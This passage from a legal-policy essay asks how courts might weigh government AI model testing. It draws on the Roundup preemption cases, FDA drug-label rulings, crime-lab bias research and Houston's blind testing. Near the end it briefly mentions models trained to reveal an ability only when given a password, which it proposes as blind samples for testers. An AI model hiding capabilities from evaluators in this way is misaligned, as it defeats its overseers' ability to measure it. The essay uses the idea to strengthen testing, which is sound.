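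Courts could instead copy the American distinction between facts and conclusions. In the earlier example of a model that failed 12 of 40 trials, they would admit the version tested, the prompts, the answers and the number of failures, but exclude the testers' view that the model was too dangerous to sell. The claimant and the developer could each hire experts to argue about what the results meant, and nobody would ask the testers to take a side.

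The distinction wouldn't be clean, because even the count of failures depends partly on the testers' judgement. Leggatt had the same difficulty with the report on the Tiger Moth crash. In a single sentence, the inspectors gave the angle they had measured between the rear fuselage and marks on the ground, and treated it as strong evidence that the plane was rotating when it hit. He saw no point in splitting up such a report, but he was writing for a judge who would decide the case alone, as English judges usually do in civil trials. An American jury would need more help. Testers could publish every answer with its score, so that another expert could rescore the borderline ones.

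Protecting what developers hand over, as England does with statements to the AAIB, would address their fears more directly. A court could refuse to order CAISI to release a developer's confidential notes unless the claimant had a strong need for them and no other source. The protection should apply only to the testers' copy. If it also covered the developer's own files, a company in Boeing's position could keep an embarrassing study out of any lawsuit by giving it to the government.

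## Pesticide and drug regulators in injury lawsuits

American juries never see the NTSB's accident reports in damages suits, but a pesticide regulator's decision can end such a suit. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a verdict for John Durnell, a Missouri man who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. Durnell had argued that Monsanto, which makes Roundup, should have put a cancer warning on the label. The Court held that he couldn't sue on that ground because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one. The government supported Monsanto on this question in 2019, opposed it in 2022 and supported it again in 2025, although EPA's view of the chemical stayed the same.

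### How EPA approves a label

Companies can't sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025) lists what a manufacturer must send, including the formula, a proposed label, and a full description of its tests and their results. The manufacturer must also flag studies that point to possible harm. EPA's staff check the manufacturer's data, read other research and decide whether the evidence is good enough, but they seldom repeat the experiments. CAISI, by contrast, runs its own tests but can't approve anything.

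To register a pesticide, EPA must conclude that it won't generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment. Officials must consider the product's economic and social benefits, so an approval is partly a judgement about which risks are worth accepting. They also check the label. If it leaves out a warning necessary to protect health, or includes a false or misleading statement, which can be an unjustified cancer warning, the pesticide is "misbranded" and nobody may sell it.

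The manufacturer must then use the approved label and get EPA's permission for all but minor changes. It must also report new evidence of harm, and EPA reviews every registration at least once every 15 years.

EPA first registered products containing glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, in 1974. It classified the chemical as a possible human carcinogen in 1985, but a scientific panel decided a year later that the evidence didn't yet allow a classification. In 1991, with more data, EPA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as a probable carcinogen. They disagree partly because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EPA assesses whether it is likely to do so at the doses people actually encounter. EPA reviewed glyphosate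 again and kept its view. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU also consider it non-carcinogenic.

The approval may still cover less than it seems to. Onder, Blair, Pals and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supplemental Brief for Respondent*, filed on Durnell's behalf, that in 2017 EPA acknowledged a need for more research on whether Roundup's other ingredients, which gardeners also spray, affect its toxicity. AI testers face a similar gap when they study a model without the safeguards its users will encounter.

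### Why approval might block a lawsuit

Americans usually sue over dangerous products under state law, but federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) explicitly bars states from imposing pesticide labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Courts count the duty to warn that a jury enforces in such a lawsuit as a state requirement, because it sets a standard for the product's label.

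Monsanto argued that EPA had considered the cancer question, approved a label with no cancer warning, and forbidden the company to change it without permission. The company said a verdict for Durnell would punish it for using the label the government required.

Durnell replied that Missouri and federal law impose the same duty to warn adequately. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), a dispute about a weedkiller that stunted peanut crops, the Supreme Court had let states enforce labelling duties that match the federal ones. Under FIFRA, registration is only initial evidence that a label complies and is no defence to a federal misbranding charge. Monsanto also could have asked EPA for a cancer warning and hadn't.

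The case therefore depended on whether EPA's approval was a command to use those exact words, which the lawsuit would contradict, or an expert opinion that the label was good enough, which a jury could weigh and disagree with.

### Changing sides

The government had switched sides on FIFRA once before the Roundup cases. In 2000 it told the Supreme Court that the statute did not bar suits like Durnell's, but five years later, in *Bates*, it supported the manufacturer. The Court ruled against the manufacturer and noted that the government had recently argued for the reading the Court was adopting.

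After IARC's classification, California moved to require cancer warnings on glyphosate products under Proposition 65, its law on toxic chemicals. In a letter dated 7 August, EPA (2019) told manufacturers that the warning was a "false and misleading statement" and that any product carrying it because of glyphosate was misbranded. The head of EPA's registration division signed the letter, which EPA issued without the public consultation that a regulation normally needs. A campaigner told the Associated Press (2019) that EPA had become glyphosate's "biggest cheerleader and defender".

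That December the government filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Monsanto at the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a business-friendly group that also sided with Monsanto. Monsanto was appealing an award of about $25 million to Edwin Hardeman, a Californian with the same cancer as Durnell. The court upheld the award in 2021, ruling that EPA's 2019 letter could not override state law because the agency had written it without any formal procedure.

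Monsanto asked the Supreme Court to review *Hardeman*, and the justices invited the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, to give the government's views. President Biden had taken office by then. In 2022 EPA told California that the agency could approve a label giving both IARC's classification and EPA's own contrary conclusion. On 10 May that year, the Solicitor General abandoned the government's earlier position in a brief to the Court.

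The government's new argument was that approving a label without a cancer warning is not the same as requiring the label to omit one. EPA's regulations didn't specifically address warnings about long-term risks. The government said EPA could have made a binding rule against cancer warnings on glyphosate but hadn't. It also acknowledged in its brief that EPA's decisions depend "in significant part" on manufacturers' studies and proposed labels, which might be inaccurate or incomplete.

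The company's allies objected to the reversal. In a letter published by the Senate Agriculture Committee (2022), Republican leaders on two congressional committees asked Biden to withdraw the brief. Law360's *Justices Should Give Feds Roundup Amicus Little Weight*, which the pesticide industry's trade association put on its website, complained that the government had not tried to explain why its previous position was wrong. The complaint was reasonable, and Monsanto's opponents made the same one three years later. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022, as the government had recommended.

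Other courts continued to disagree in 2024, when the Eleventh Circuit ruled against Monsanto and the Third Circuit ruled for it in *Schaffner v. Monsanto*. The Third Circuit relied on EPA's label approval and its rules against unapproved changes. Early in 2025 a Missouri appeals court found *Schaffner* unpersuasive and upheld Durnell's award.

In December 2025, under President Trump, the government urged the Supreme Court to take Durnell's case and supported Monsanto again. DTN's *US Backs Bayer SCOTUS Roundup Petition* (2025) quotes the government as citing the *Schaffner* ruling and "the change in administration". Onder and colleagues called this "political ping-pong" and unfairly claimed that the change of administration was the only reason given. But *Schaffner* was a better reason for the Supreme Court to answer the question than for the government to change its own answer. The government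 didn't point to any new finding about glyphosate.

EPA's general counsel and two other EPA lawyers signed the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2026), filed in March. U.S. Right to Know's *Trump administration asks Supreme Court to back Bayer again* reported that three of the nine signatories had worked for law firms that had represented Bayer, Monsanto's owner. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against the industry, and lawyers at big firms often move into government, so the signatories' past employment proves little about their motives. On the other side, former EPA officials joined the Environmental Protection Network (2026) in a brief for Durnell.

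### The ruling in *Durnell*

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh treated the approved label as a federal requirement because a manufacturer that departs from it risks penalties. He relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which held that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a medical device blocks state-law claims that would require different safety measures. He also wrote that the rule against using registration as a defence in FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, applies only to charges that EPA itself brings.

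Kavanaugh agreed with the government's view that FIFRA blocked the lawsuit, but he reached that conclusion himself rather than deferring. He used the government's statements on two smaller points. He read the regulation to mean that Monsanto needed permission to add a cancer warning and couldn't add one as a minor change, and he quoted the government's brief and oral argument in support. He also accepted the government lawyer's assurance to the justices that EPA never accuses a company of misbranding for using the approved label.

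Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disputed both points. She called the reading of the regulation "litigation-created" because the text covers immediate dangers such as eye irritation. She also found at least six occasions when EPA had let manufacturers, including a Bayer subsidiary, add state-specific cancer warnings as minor changes.

Her evidence on the other point was a case from 2000 in which EPA penalised Monsanto itself. EPA had approved the label of a ready-to-use Roundup product in 1999, then discovered that the product could leak onto the user, and imposed civil penalties because the label didn't say so. Kavanaugh doesn't discuss that case in his opinion, but he did write that Durnell would lose even if EPA someday brought such a charge.

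An agency's enforcement record is a matter of fact, and at a trial Durnell's lawyers could have questioned an EPA official about it under oath. In the Supreme Court, a government lawyer described the record instead, and nobody could cross-examine the lawyer. The same could happen if a Justice Department lawyer summarised CAISI's testing practice for a judge, so it would help if testers published a record that others could check the summary against.

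Neither opinion mentions that the government had argued the reverse in 2022. The majority also gave little attention to problems with the scientific review. In June 2022, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the Ninth Circuit had struck down the human-health part of EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate and asked for "further analysis and explanation". EPA withdrew the decision but maintained that its findings weren't necessarily wrong. Kavanaugh cited that ruling in a parenthesis, which he could do because earlier approvals of the label still stood. As a result, though, injured people can't challenge in front of a jury a scientific conclusion whose most recent full explanation had failed in court.

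The ruling could sharply reduce Bayer's liability in tens of thousands of cases, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). States can still ban a pesticide, and claims that don't concern labels may survive. For instance, Durnell's lawyers had complained about an advertisement in which a man sprayed Roundup in short sleeves and without gloves.

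### Three rulings on drug labels

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and their labels much as the EPA approves pesticides. Congress wrote no clause like FIFRA's for prescription drugs, so manufacturers usually argue that they couldn't obey both state and federal law. The Supreme Court has given the FDA's views on that argument very different weight from case to case.

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The label warned of the danger but didn't tell staff to avoid the riskier way of giving the drug. Wyeth argued that federal law blocked her claim, citing the preamble to a 2006 FDA regulation in which the agency said that its labelling decisions generally override state law. The FDA had said the opposite when it proposed the regulation in 2000, and it changed its position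 without letting the states comment.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court gave the FDA's preamble no deference. Justice John Paul Stevens criticized the lack of consultation and the FDA's reversal of a longstanding position without explaining how decades of lawsuits had interfered with its work. The Court also gave no deference to the government's brief supporting Wyeth, because it departed from the FDA's view at the time Levine was injured. Drug companies can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, so the Court required "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected it, which Wyeth did not have.

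*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) concerned generic drugs, whose labels must match those of the brand-name versions. Two women had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic medicine for digestive problems. They argued that the makers could have strengthened the warning on their own, as Wyeth could, or written to doctors. The FDA said in a brief that its regulations allowed neither. Under the doctrine of the time, an agency's reading of its own regulations controlled unless it was plainly wrong, and five justices accepted the FDA's reading.

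The government sided with the women. It thought the makers should have asked the FDA to help change the label, and that federal law therefore didn't protect them. The majority accepted the FDA's account of the regulations but held that federal law blocked the suits, because the makers couldn't change the label without the government's help. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court doesn't defer to an agency on whether state law must give way. A judge could likewise trust a testing body's account of a test while rejecting its view of who should win.

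The Court has since made it harder for agencies to win that way. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges defer to an agency's reading of its regulation only if the regulation is truly ambiguous and the reading is the agency's considered position, not one adopted for the lawsuit.

In *Merck v. Albrecht*, also from 2019, hundreds of patients said that Merck should have warned that its bone drug Fosamax could lead to unusual thigh fractures. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures" in 2008, which the FDA rejected the next year. The FDA required a warning about the thigh fractures in 2011, after most of the injuries. Merck said that the FDA had rejected the 2008 proposal because the agency doubted the risk, and the patients said that the agency had objected to Merck's wording, which made serious breaks sound minor.

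The government supported Merck, but the Court looked to what the FDA had formally decided at the time. To block a claim, a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it wouldn't approve the change. Only an action with the force of law counts, such as a regulation or a formal rejection. The justices also held that a judge, not a jury, decides this question, and sent the case back.

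### What earned weight

In all these cases, the judges cared most about what the agency had done before anyone sued. EPA had approved Roundup's label for decades before Durnell went to court, while the FDA wrote its preamble when Levine's case was already under way. The rule against hearsay similarly treats documents prepared for a lawsuit with suspicion.

Formal procedure mattered because it lets opponents object and commits the agency to a decision. A division director's letter did not help Monsanto in 2021 the way EPA's approval of the label did in 2026. The agency's reasons also mattered. Stevens might have taken the FDA's change of position more seriously if the agency had described a case in which a jury's verdict led doctors to misuse a drug.

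The importance of consistency is harder to judge. It is one of the *Skidmore* factors, and inconsistency contributed to the rejection of the FDA's preamble, yet the government changed sides twice in the Roundup cases and won. The most likely explanation is that Kavanaugh didn't need the government's opinion, because he had the approvals and the text of FIFRA, and after *Loper Bright* he had to interpret the statute himself. A change of position probably does the most damage when a court would be relying mainly on the agency's opinion.

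CAISI's findings would usually be in that weaker position. It approves nothing, so no court could treat its silence as a federal command. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous medical advice and the developer replied that CAISI had tested the model and raised no objection, a judge applying the questions from *Albrecht* would ask whether the developer had told CAISI what it knew about medical errors, and whether CAISI had examined them and reached a conclusion. If CAISI had tested only the model's hacking skills, its lack of objection would not be evidence that the model's medical advice was safe.

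This also shows why a developer might prefer a regulator with power to approve models. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a regulator's finding can help an injured person prove a defect, but EPA's approval ended Durnell's claim. For approval of an AI model to end claims in this way, Congress would have to write that effect into law, as it did in FIFRA.

### How often the Court agrees

William Eskridge and Lauren Baer, in *The Continuum of Deference* (2008), studied 1,014 Supreme Court decisions from 1984 to 2006 that involved an agency's reading of a statute. In about 18% of them, the justices drew on the agency's views from a brief, a manual or other informal guidance without applying a named deference doctrine. The justices accepted the agency's reading in about 81% of those cases, compared with about 66% of the cases in which they didn't defer to the agency at all.

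The gap suggests that the agency's informal views have at most a modest influence. If the justices would have agreed with the agency in 66 cases out of 100 anyway, those views could account for no more than 15 of the 81 agreements. Even those 15 might have other causes. The government chooses many of the cases where it files a brief, and its lawyers avoid arguments they expect to lose. Judges may also cite a brief because it supports a conclusion they had already reached.

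The Roundup cases show the problem with counting how often the Supreme Court follows the government's advice. It did so when it declined to hear *Hardeman* in 2022, when it agreed to hear *Durnell* in January 2026, and when it ruled for Monsanto in June. That would count as three agreements out of three, even though the government had reversed itself on the central legal question. The first two decisions have a simpler explanation. The justices usually wait for lower courts to disagree before they take a case, and the federal appeals courts did not disagree until 2024.

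### Did the reversals damage trust?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the government's changes of side reduced public trust in EPA's safety reviews. Bayer's chief executive, Bill Anderson, told reporters after the ruling that the litigation "has impacted public trust", but he gave no measurement and was talking about the lawsuits, not the government's briefs. Protesters gathered outside the Supreme Court in April to support people who blamed Roundup for their illnesses, but they might well have come even if the government had never changed its position.

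There are reasons to think the damage was small. EPA kept its legal and scientific views apart. In 2022, while the government was opposing Monsanto, EPA told California it stood behind its "robust scientific evaluation" of glyphosate. Seven justices appointed by presidents of both parties then accepted that evaluation without remarking on the government's reversals. Agreement among foreign regulators also gave people a check on EPA's conclusion that didn't depend on American politics.

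EPA now has a stake in whether glyphosate causes cancer. If its scientists found a cancer risk in a future review, they would embarrass lawyers who had just persuaded the Supreme Court to rely on the agency's earlier conclusion. Trump has also signed an order to increase American production of glyphosate. The scientists may ignore both pressures, and there is no evidence that either has influenced them, but EPA could have avoided the pressure from the court case by leaving the legal argument entirely to the Justice Department.

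The most serious challenge to the science came days after the government's December brief, when a toxicology journal retracted a 2000 study that had found Roundup safe. The journal retracted it because Monsanto employees had helped draft it without saying so. Onder and colleagues, speaking for one side in the dispute, called the study a centrepiece of EPA's conclusion. It was a review of other people's experiments, so EPA could still consult the originals. Internal documents from earlier Roundup lawsuits had revealed Monsanto's role. Jackson argued in her dissent that such suits give manufacturers a reason to keep up with evidence of harm. With fewer suits, EPA will depend more on what manufacturers choose to tell it.

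## Crime laboratories and the pull toward one side

Crime laboratory analysts test a suspected drug, a bullet or a bloodstain and then explain the result under oath, usually as witnesses for the prosecution, whereas EPA's scientists in the Roundup cases could leave most of the arguing to government lawyers. Many American crime laboratories also belong to the police or a prosecutor's office, so the analyst may work for the agency that arrested the defendant. Crime laboratories are therefore a close test of what happens when a public body's testers regularly give evidence for one side, as CAISI's staff would if they became expert witnesses.

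Money can add to the pressure. In parts of the United States, laboratories receive payment when their results lead to guilty verdicts, according to research covered by Big Think. Some states raise the money by charging convicted defendants a laboratory fee.

### An experiment with a fake client

Experts on opposite sides of real trials often disagree in the direction that suits whoever hired them. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a study of 23 Texas trials in which prosecution experts scored sex offenders as much more psychopathic than defence experts did. But lawyers may simply choose experts who already agree with them, and experts also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists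 about death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse.

Testing whether being hired changes an expert's opinion requires assigning experts to sides at random. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues did this in an experiment published in 2013. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training, followed by paid work for what looked like a real legal client. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training, and 108 returned about three weeks later to score offenders' files for $400.

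Each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the defence and the other half that he worked for the prosecution. According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), his pitch to each group was mild. He told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and the prosecution group that the offenders his unit took to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow.

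Everyone then scored the same three past cases, with the names removed, and some participants also scored a fourth, about a man with very few psychopathic traits. The researchers discarded the scores of four people who guessed that the job was fake. The final analysis covered 99 experts, 50 in the prosecution group and 49 in the defence group.

The evaluators used two scoring tools. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items and a maximum score of 40, and 30 is the conventional threshold for psychopathy. Many items depend on the evaluator's impression of the person, such as whether he is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R predicts reoffending from ten mostly factual items, such as the offender's age and past convictions, and has a maximum score of 12.

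| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert judges | Personality and behaviour, often from impressions | Mostly facts in the file |
| Gap between the two groups (effect size) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Opposing pairs far apart in the expected direction | 29% | 18% to 20% |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a prosecution expert would outscore a defence expert on the same man about 65% to 73% of the time with the PCL-R, and about 54% to 62% of the time with the Static-99R. Without bias, the figure would be 50%. RSOL Wisconsin reports that the Static-99R gap was statistically significant in one case out of four, but Short reports that it was significant in none.

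The difference between the tools probably comes from how much they leave to the scorer's judgement. Two people reading the same criminal record should count the same number of convictions, but they can honestly disagree about whether a man is charming, and a slight wish to help the client can sway their answers. Across twenty judgements, small biases in the same direction add up to a noticeable gap.

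Two scores counted as "far apart" if they differed by more than two standard errors, or about six points on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce a gap that large, with the prosecution higher, in fewer than 3% of pairs. But that figure assumes that experts are as consistent as the tool's published research suggests, and these experts were less consistent. In one case, RSOL Wisconsin reports, the prosecution group's scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and the defence group's from about 17 to 34. A rough calculation from the effect sizes suggests that, with scores this scattered, the prosecution's score would be six points higher in about one pair in six even without any allegiance. Allegiance raised this to 29%, so its effect was real, but much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists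 Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* similarly reports that, among 558 Texas offenders, differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in PCL-R scores.

The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both. It may understate the effect in real cases, where experts work with a lawyer for weeks and choose whom to interview. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, not every expert was biased. Those who were didn't seem to know it. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, older experts named newcomers, newcomers named older experts, and public employees named private practitioners.

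### Later experiments

Other researchers have had mixed results. Short describes a 2016 study in which 25 experts read a police interview with a child. Those assigned to the prosecution made a much higher proportion of statements that helped it (effect size 0.84), and the bias was clearest when the interview had no glaring faults. In the second experiment of *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023), 205 law and criminology students reached much the same view of an abuse case whether they had a letter from the prosecutor, a letter from the defence lawyer or no letter. An earlier team had found a bias using almost the same materials.

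Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested 159 people in Germany who had some training in assessing witnesses. Participants working for the defence and those working for the child's lawyer didn't differ significantly in how credible they rated the child (p = 0.060), but those working for the defence relied more on evidence against the child's account (p = 0.047). Both results are close to the usual 5% threshold for significance, so neither is strong evidence.

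The most likely reason for the difference is that Murrie's participants believed they had a real client. The German participants received a voucher worth €5 or €7 for a half-hour online task, and the students only imagined that they were experts. The students also lived in Belgium and the Netherlands, where courts investigate cases themselves and experts have less reason to see lawyers as opposing sides. AI testers are closer to Murrie's participants, because they know who employs them and what is at stake.

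Attempts to remove the bias by instruction have mostly failed. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare rival explanations in a structured table, which made no significant difference. Short had 38 people read materials from the defence and gave some of them a summary of an expert's duty to be impartial, but the summary didn't reduce the bias. That is discouraging for the English rule that an expert's first duty is to the court, although 38 people are too few to detect a modest improvement.

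Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested a stronger remedy, in which opposing experts write a joint report on where they agree and disagree and then testify together. The two sides stayed just as far apart. But the researchers had assigned clinicians to sides based on their existing attitudes, so the gap may reflect firmly held opinions rather than a client's influence.

### The FBI's hair examiners

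Before DNA testing became routine, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. They could sometimes rule a suspect out. If the hairs looked alike, examiners could say that the suspect was a possible source, but not how likely that was, because nobody knew how common each hair feature was in the population.

Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests cleared three men in whose cases FBI hair examiners had overstated their findings in testimony. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* describes the method. The four organisations first agreed on what the science allowed an examiner to say. Reviewers from the FBI and the two outside groups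 then checked the transcripts independently and discussed any differences. The Justice Department told the defendants or their lawyers the results.

The review looked for three kinds of overstatement. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains two of them. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair came from one particular person. Some gave a statistical probability for the match without data to support it. Some cited the number of hairs they had compared over their careers as if that made the match more certain.

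By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases involving microscopic hair analysis. In 268 of them, an examiner had given incriminating testimony at trial, and 257 of those transcripts, or 96%, contained errors. Thirty-five of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of the 33 had already been executed, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners had made errors in testimony or reports.

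*DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015), a news report, reported that examiners had overstated matches in ways that favoured prosecutors. But the 96% counts only incriminating testimony and leaves out examiners who ruled out a suspect too confidently, so the review can't show whether examiners exaggerated more often for prosecutors than for defendants. It also didn't establish that the defendants were innocent or that the hairs came from someone else. A 2002 FBI study is better evidence on where the hairs came from. In that study, DNA tests contradicted 9 of 80 microscopic matches, or about 11%.

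The review offers even less evidence about motive. Twenty-six of 28 examiners probably did not decide separately to help prosecutors, and it is more likely that they learned the same bad habits from each other. A reader can't tell from a transcript whether an examiner wanted a conviction or was repeating what a supervisor had taught. The FBI and the Justice Department promised a separate, independent investigation of how the errors had happened. Still, the habits lasted for more than two decades in a laboratory whose usual clients were prosecutors, who had little reason to complain that an expert sounded too sure.

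### Taking laboratories away from the police

In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, urged Congress to pay states and cities to remove every public crime laboratory from the control of police and prosecutors. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) note in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that the academy's research arm warned that forensic scientists are prone to bias when they depend on the people requesting their work. Congress did not create the agency meant to distribute the money, and many laboratories remain under the police.

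Nobody appears to have compared the error rates of police laboratories with those of independent ones, so the case for independence rests mostly on common sense. One example suggests that independence isn't enough by itself. Washington, D.C. opened a laboratory independent of its police in 2012, and the laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021 amid allegations that managers had concealed conflicting findings about bullet casings.

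The other example is a Massachusetts drug laboratory that belonged to the state's public health department, not the police. Annie Dookhan, a chemist there, knew which results the police wanted and exchanged friendly emails with prosecutors. She falsified results for years, apparently to look productive. In 2017 the state's courts threw out more than 21,000 drug convictions because of her.

Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would likewise mean that its scientists no longer worked for the official who signs export orders, but they could still learn which result that official hoped for.

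### Hidden tests in Houston

In 2014 an independent body, the Houston Forensic Science Center, took over Houston's police crime laboratory. The laboratory had had such serious problems that the city closed its DNA section in 2002, and a man whom its work had helped to convict of rape went free the next year.

The center's quality staff prepare fake cases with known answers and mix them with real ones. Analysts in an ordinary proficiency test know they are being tested and can take extra care, but Houston's analysts usually don't know. Between 2015 and 2018 the staff submitted 973 of these blind samples, of which analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. In 144 blind fingerprint cases over about two and a half years, examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, although they made other errors, such as missing a match.

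These are good results, but the center collected them itself and has no comparable figures from before blind testing began, so they don't show that blind testing made the work more accurate. Analysts may also feel less pressure on a fake case than on a notorious murder. The results are useful mainly because they let the center give a judge an error rate measured under nearly normal working conditions, which few laboratories can do.

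Houston also uses case managers, who deal with the police and can keep analysts from hearing details they don't need, such as a suspect's confession. The evidence that such details matter is striking but small. In a 2006 experiment, researchers gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in a famous case. Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one repeated the original answer.

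Murrie's institute at the University of Virginia has reached a similar conclusion about psychologists. Its *Innovative Referral Strategies* recommends changing how experts receive their cases, and the institute has tried some of the changes in its own clinic. This seems wiser than asking experts to be careful, given how badly participants judged their own bias.

### Questioning the person who ran the test

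After *Melendez-Diaz* stopped prosecutors from submitting a certificate in place of the analyst's testimony, some sent a different analyst to testify from the first one's notes. Dixon explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony* that courts disagreed about whether this was allowed. In *Smith v. Arizona*, the analyst who had tested the suspected drugs had left the laboratory, and a colleague who had taken no part in the tests identified the substances from her records.

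On 21 June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the defendant. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona*, the defendant's right to confront witnesses comes into play when a substitute supports an opinion by repeating an absent analyst's statements that support it only if they are true, because the jury is then being asked to believe the absent analyst. But that right covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use in a prosecution. The justices left open whether the notes in this case were testimonial, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024). They sent the case back to Arizona's courts.

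The right to confront witnesses would seldom help in AI disputes, because it belongs only to defendants in criminal cases. Suppose prosecutors charged a hacker and wanted to use a CAISI test to show what the hacker's AI model could do. A test run for the case would probably be testimonial, and the tester would have to appear. A routine evaluation from before the crime probably wouldn't be testimonial. The practical problem in *Smith* could also arise outside criminal cases, because testing bodies often lose staff, and a colleague who wasn't there can't say why the team dropped the first set of prompts. Detailed notes help, but a court may still want to hear from the person who made the choice.

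Cross-examination alone has a poor record of catching errors. The defence could question the examiner in all 268 hair trials, yet juries heard overstatements in 257 of them. Defence lawyers often had no expert of their own to tell them that a claim was wrong. Dookhan worked at the laboratory that issued the certificates in *Melendez-Diaz*, though she hadn't signed them, and she went on falsifying results after the ruling while testifying in court. Her colleagues and supervisors eventually caught her over missing signatures for drug samples. An AI developer would be better placed than most defendants because it employs people who understand the tests, but an injured patient would not.

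### Judgement in AI tests

Testers of AI models choose the prompts, set the number of attempts and grade borderline answers, as in the example of 12 failures in 40 trials. These choices leave them as much room for judgement as someone scoring a man's charm has. Beerdsen (2025), in *Unsticking Litigation Science*, calls this freedom "analytical flexibility" and argues that academic researchers have worked to reduce it while research done for lawsuits has fallen behind.

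Nobody appears to have repeated Murrie's experiment with AI testers, so the size of any bias is unknown. There is little reason to expect AI testers to be free of bias, since experienced psychologists, freshly trained and using a well-studied tool, shifted their scores after a 15-minute chat.

Automated scoring should help in the way the Static-99R did. When a model has to find a hidden flag, software checks whether it found the right one, so a tester's hopes can't change the result. If the testing body publishes its code, outsiders can repeat the scoring and, for a model on public sale, the whole test. But testers still decide how hard to try to draw out an ability before scoring starts, and they still write the report.

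Evaluators can slant a report through how they present a score, even when the score itself is unbiased. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a study of how evaluators prefer to present results from the Static-99R, the more objective tool. Defence evaluators tended to favour five-year reoffending rates and margins of error, which make an offender look less dangerous or the prediction less certain. Prosecution evaluators preferred ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk groups. The preferences of evaluators employed by state agencies, the nearest equivalent to CAISI's staff, were closer to those of prosecution evaluators. A testing body could guard against this by settling on a report format that includes the margin of error before it sees any results.

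Testing bodies could also follow Houston's example. One team could run the models while another graded the answers without knowing which developer's model had produced them or why the test was requested. The blinding wouldn't be perfect, because an answer's style may reveal which model wrote it, but it would have been a useful precaution when CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones in July.

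A testing body could also use blind samples. Researchers have trained models that reveal an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and the body's quality staff could slip one into the queue to see whether testers find the hidden ability. They could also give two teams the same model, telling one team that the government is about to ban it and the other that the government is about to buy it. If the teams' results differed, the body would have a measure of its own bias after a few weeks' work.

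Someone other than a tool's creators should run important tests of it. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tools for predicting reoffending. The tools predicted better in studies by their own creators (a correlation of 0.37) than in studies by independent researchers (0.28). The creators may have used the tools more skilfully, but a court can't tell skill from bias without the independent result.

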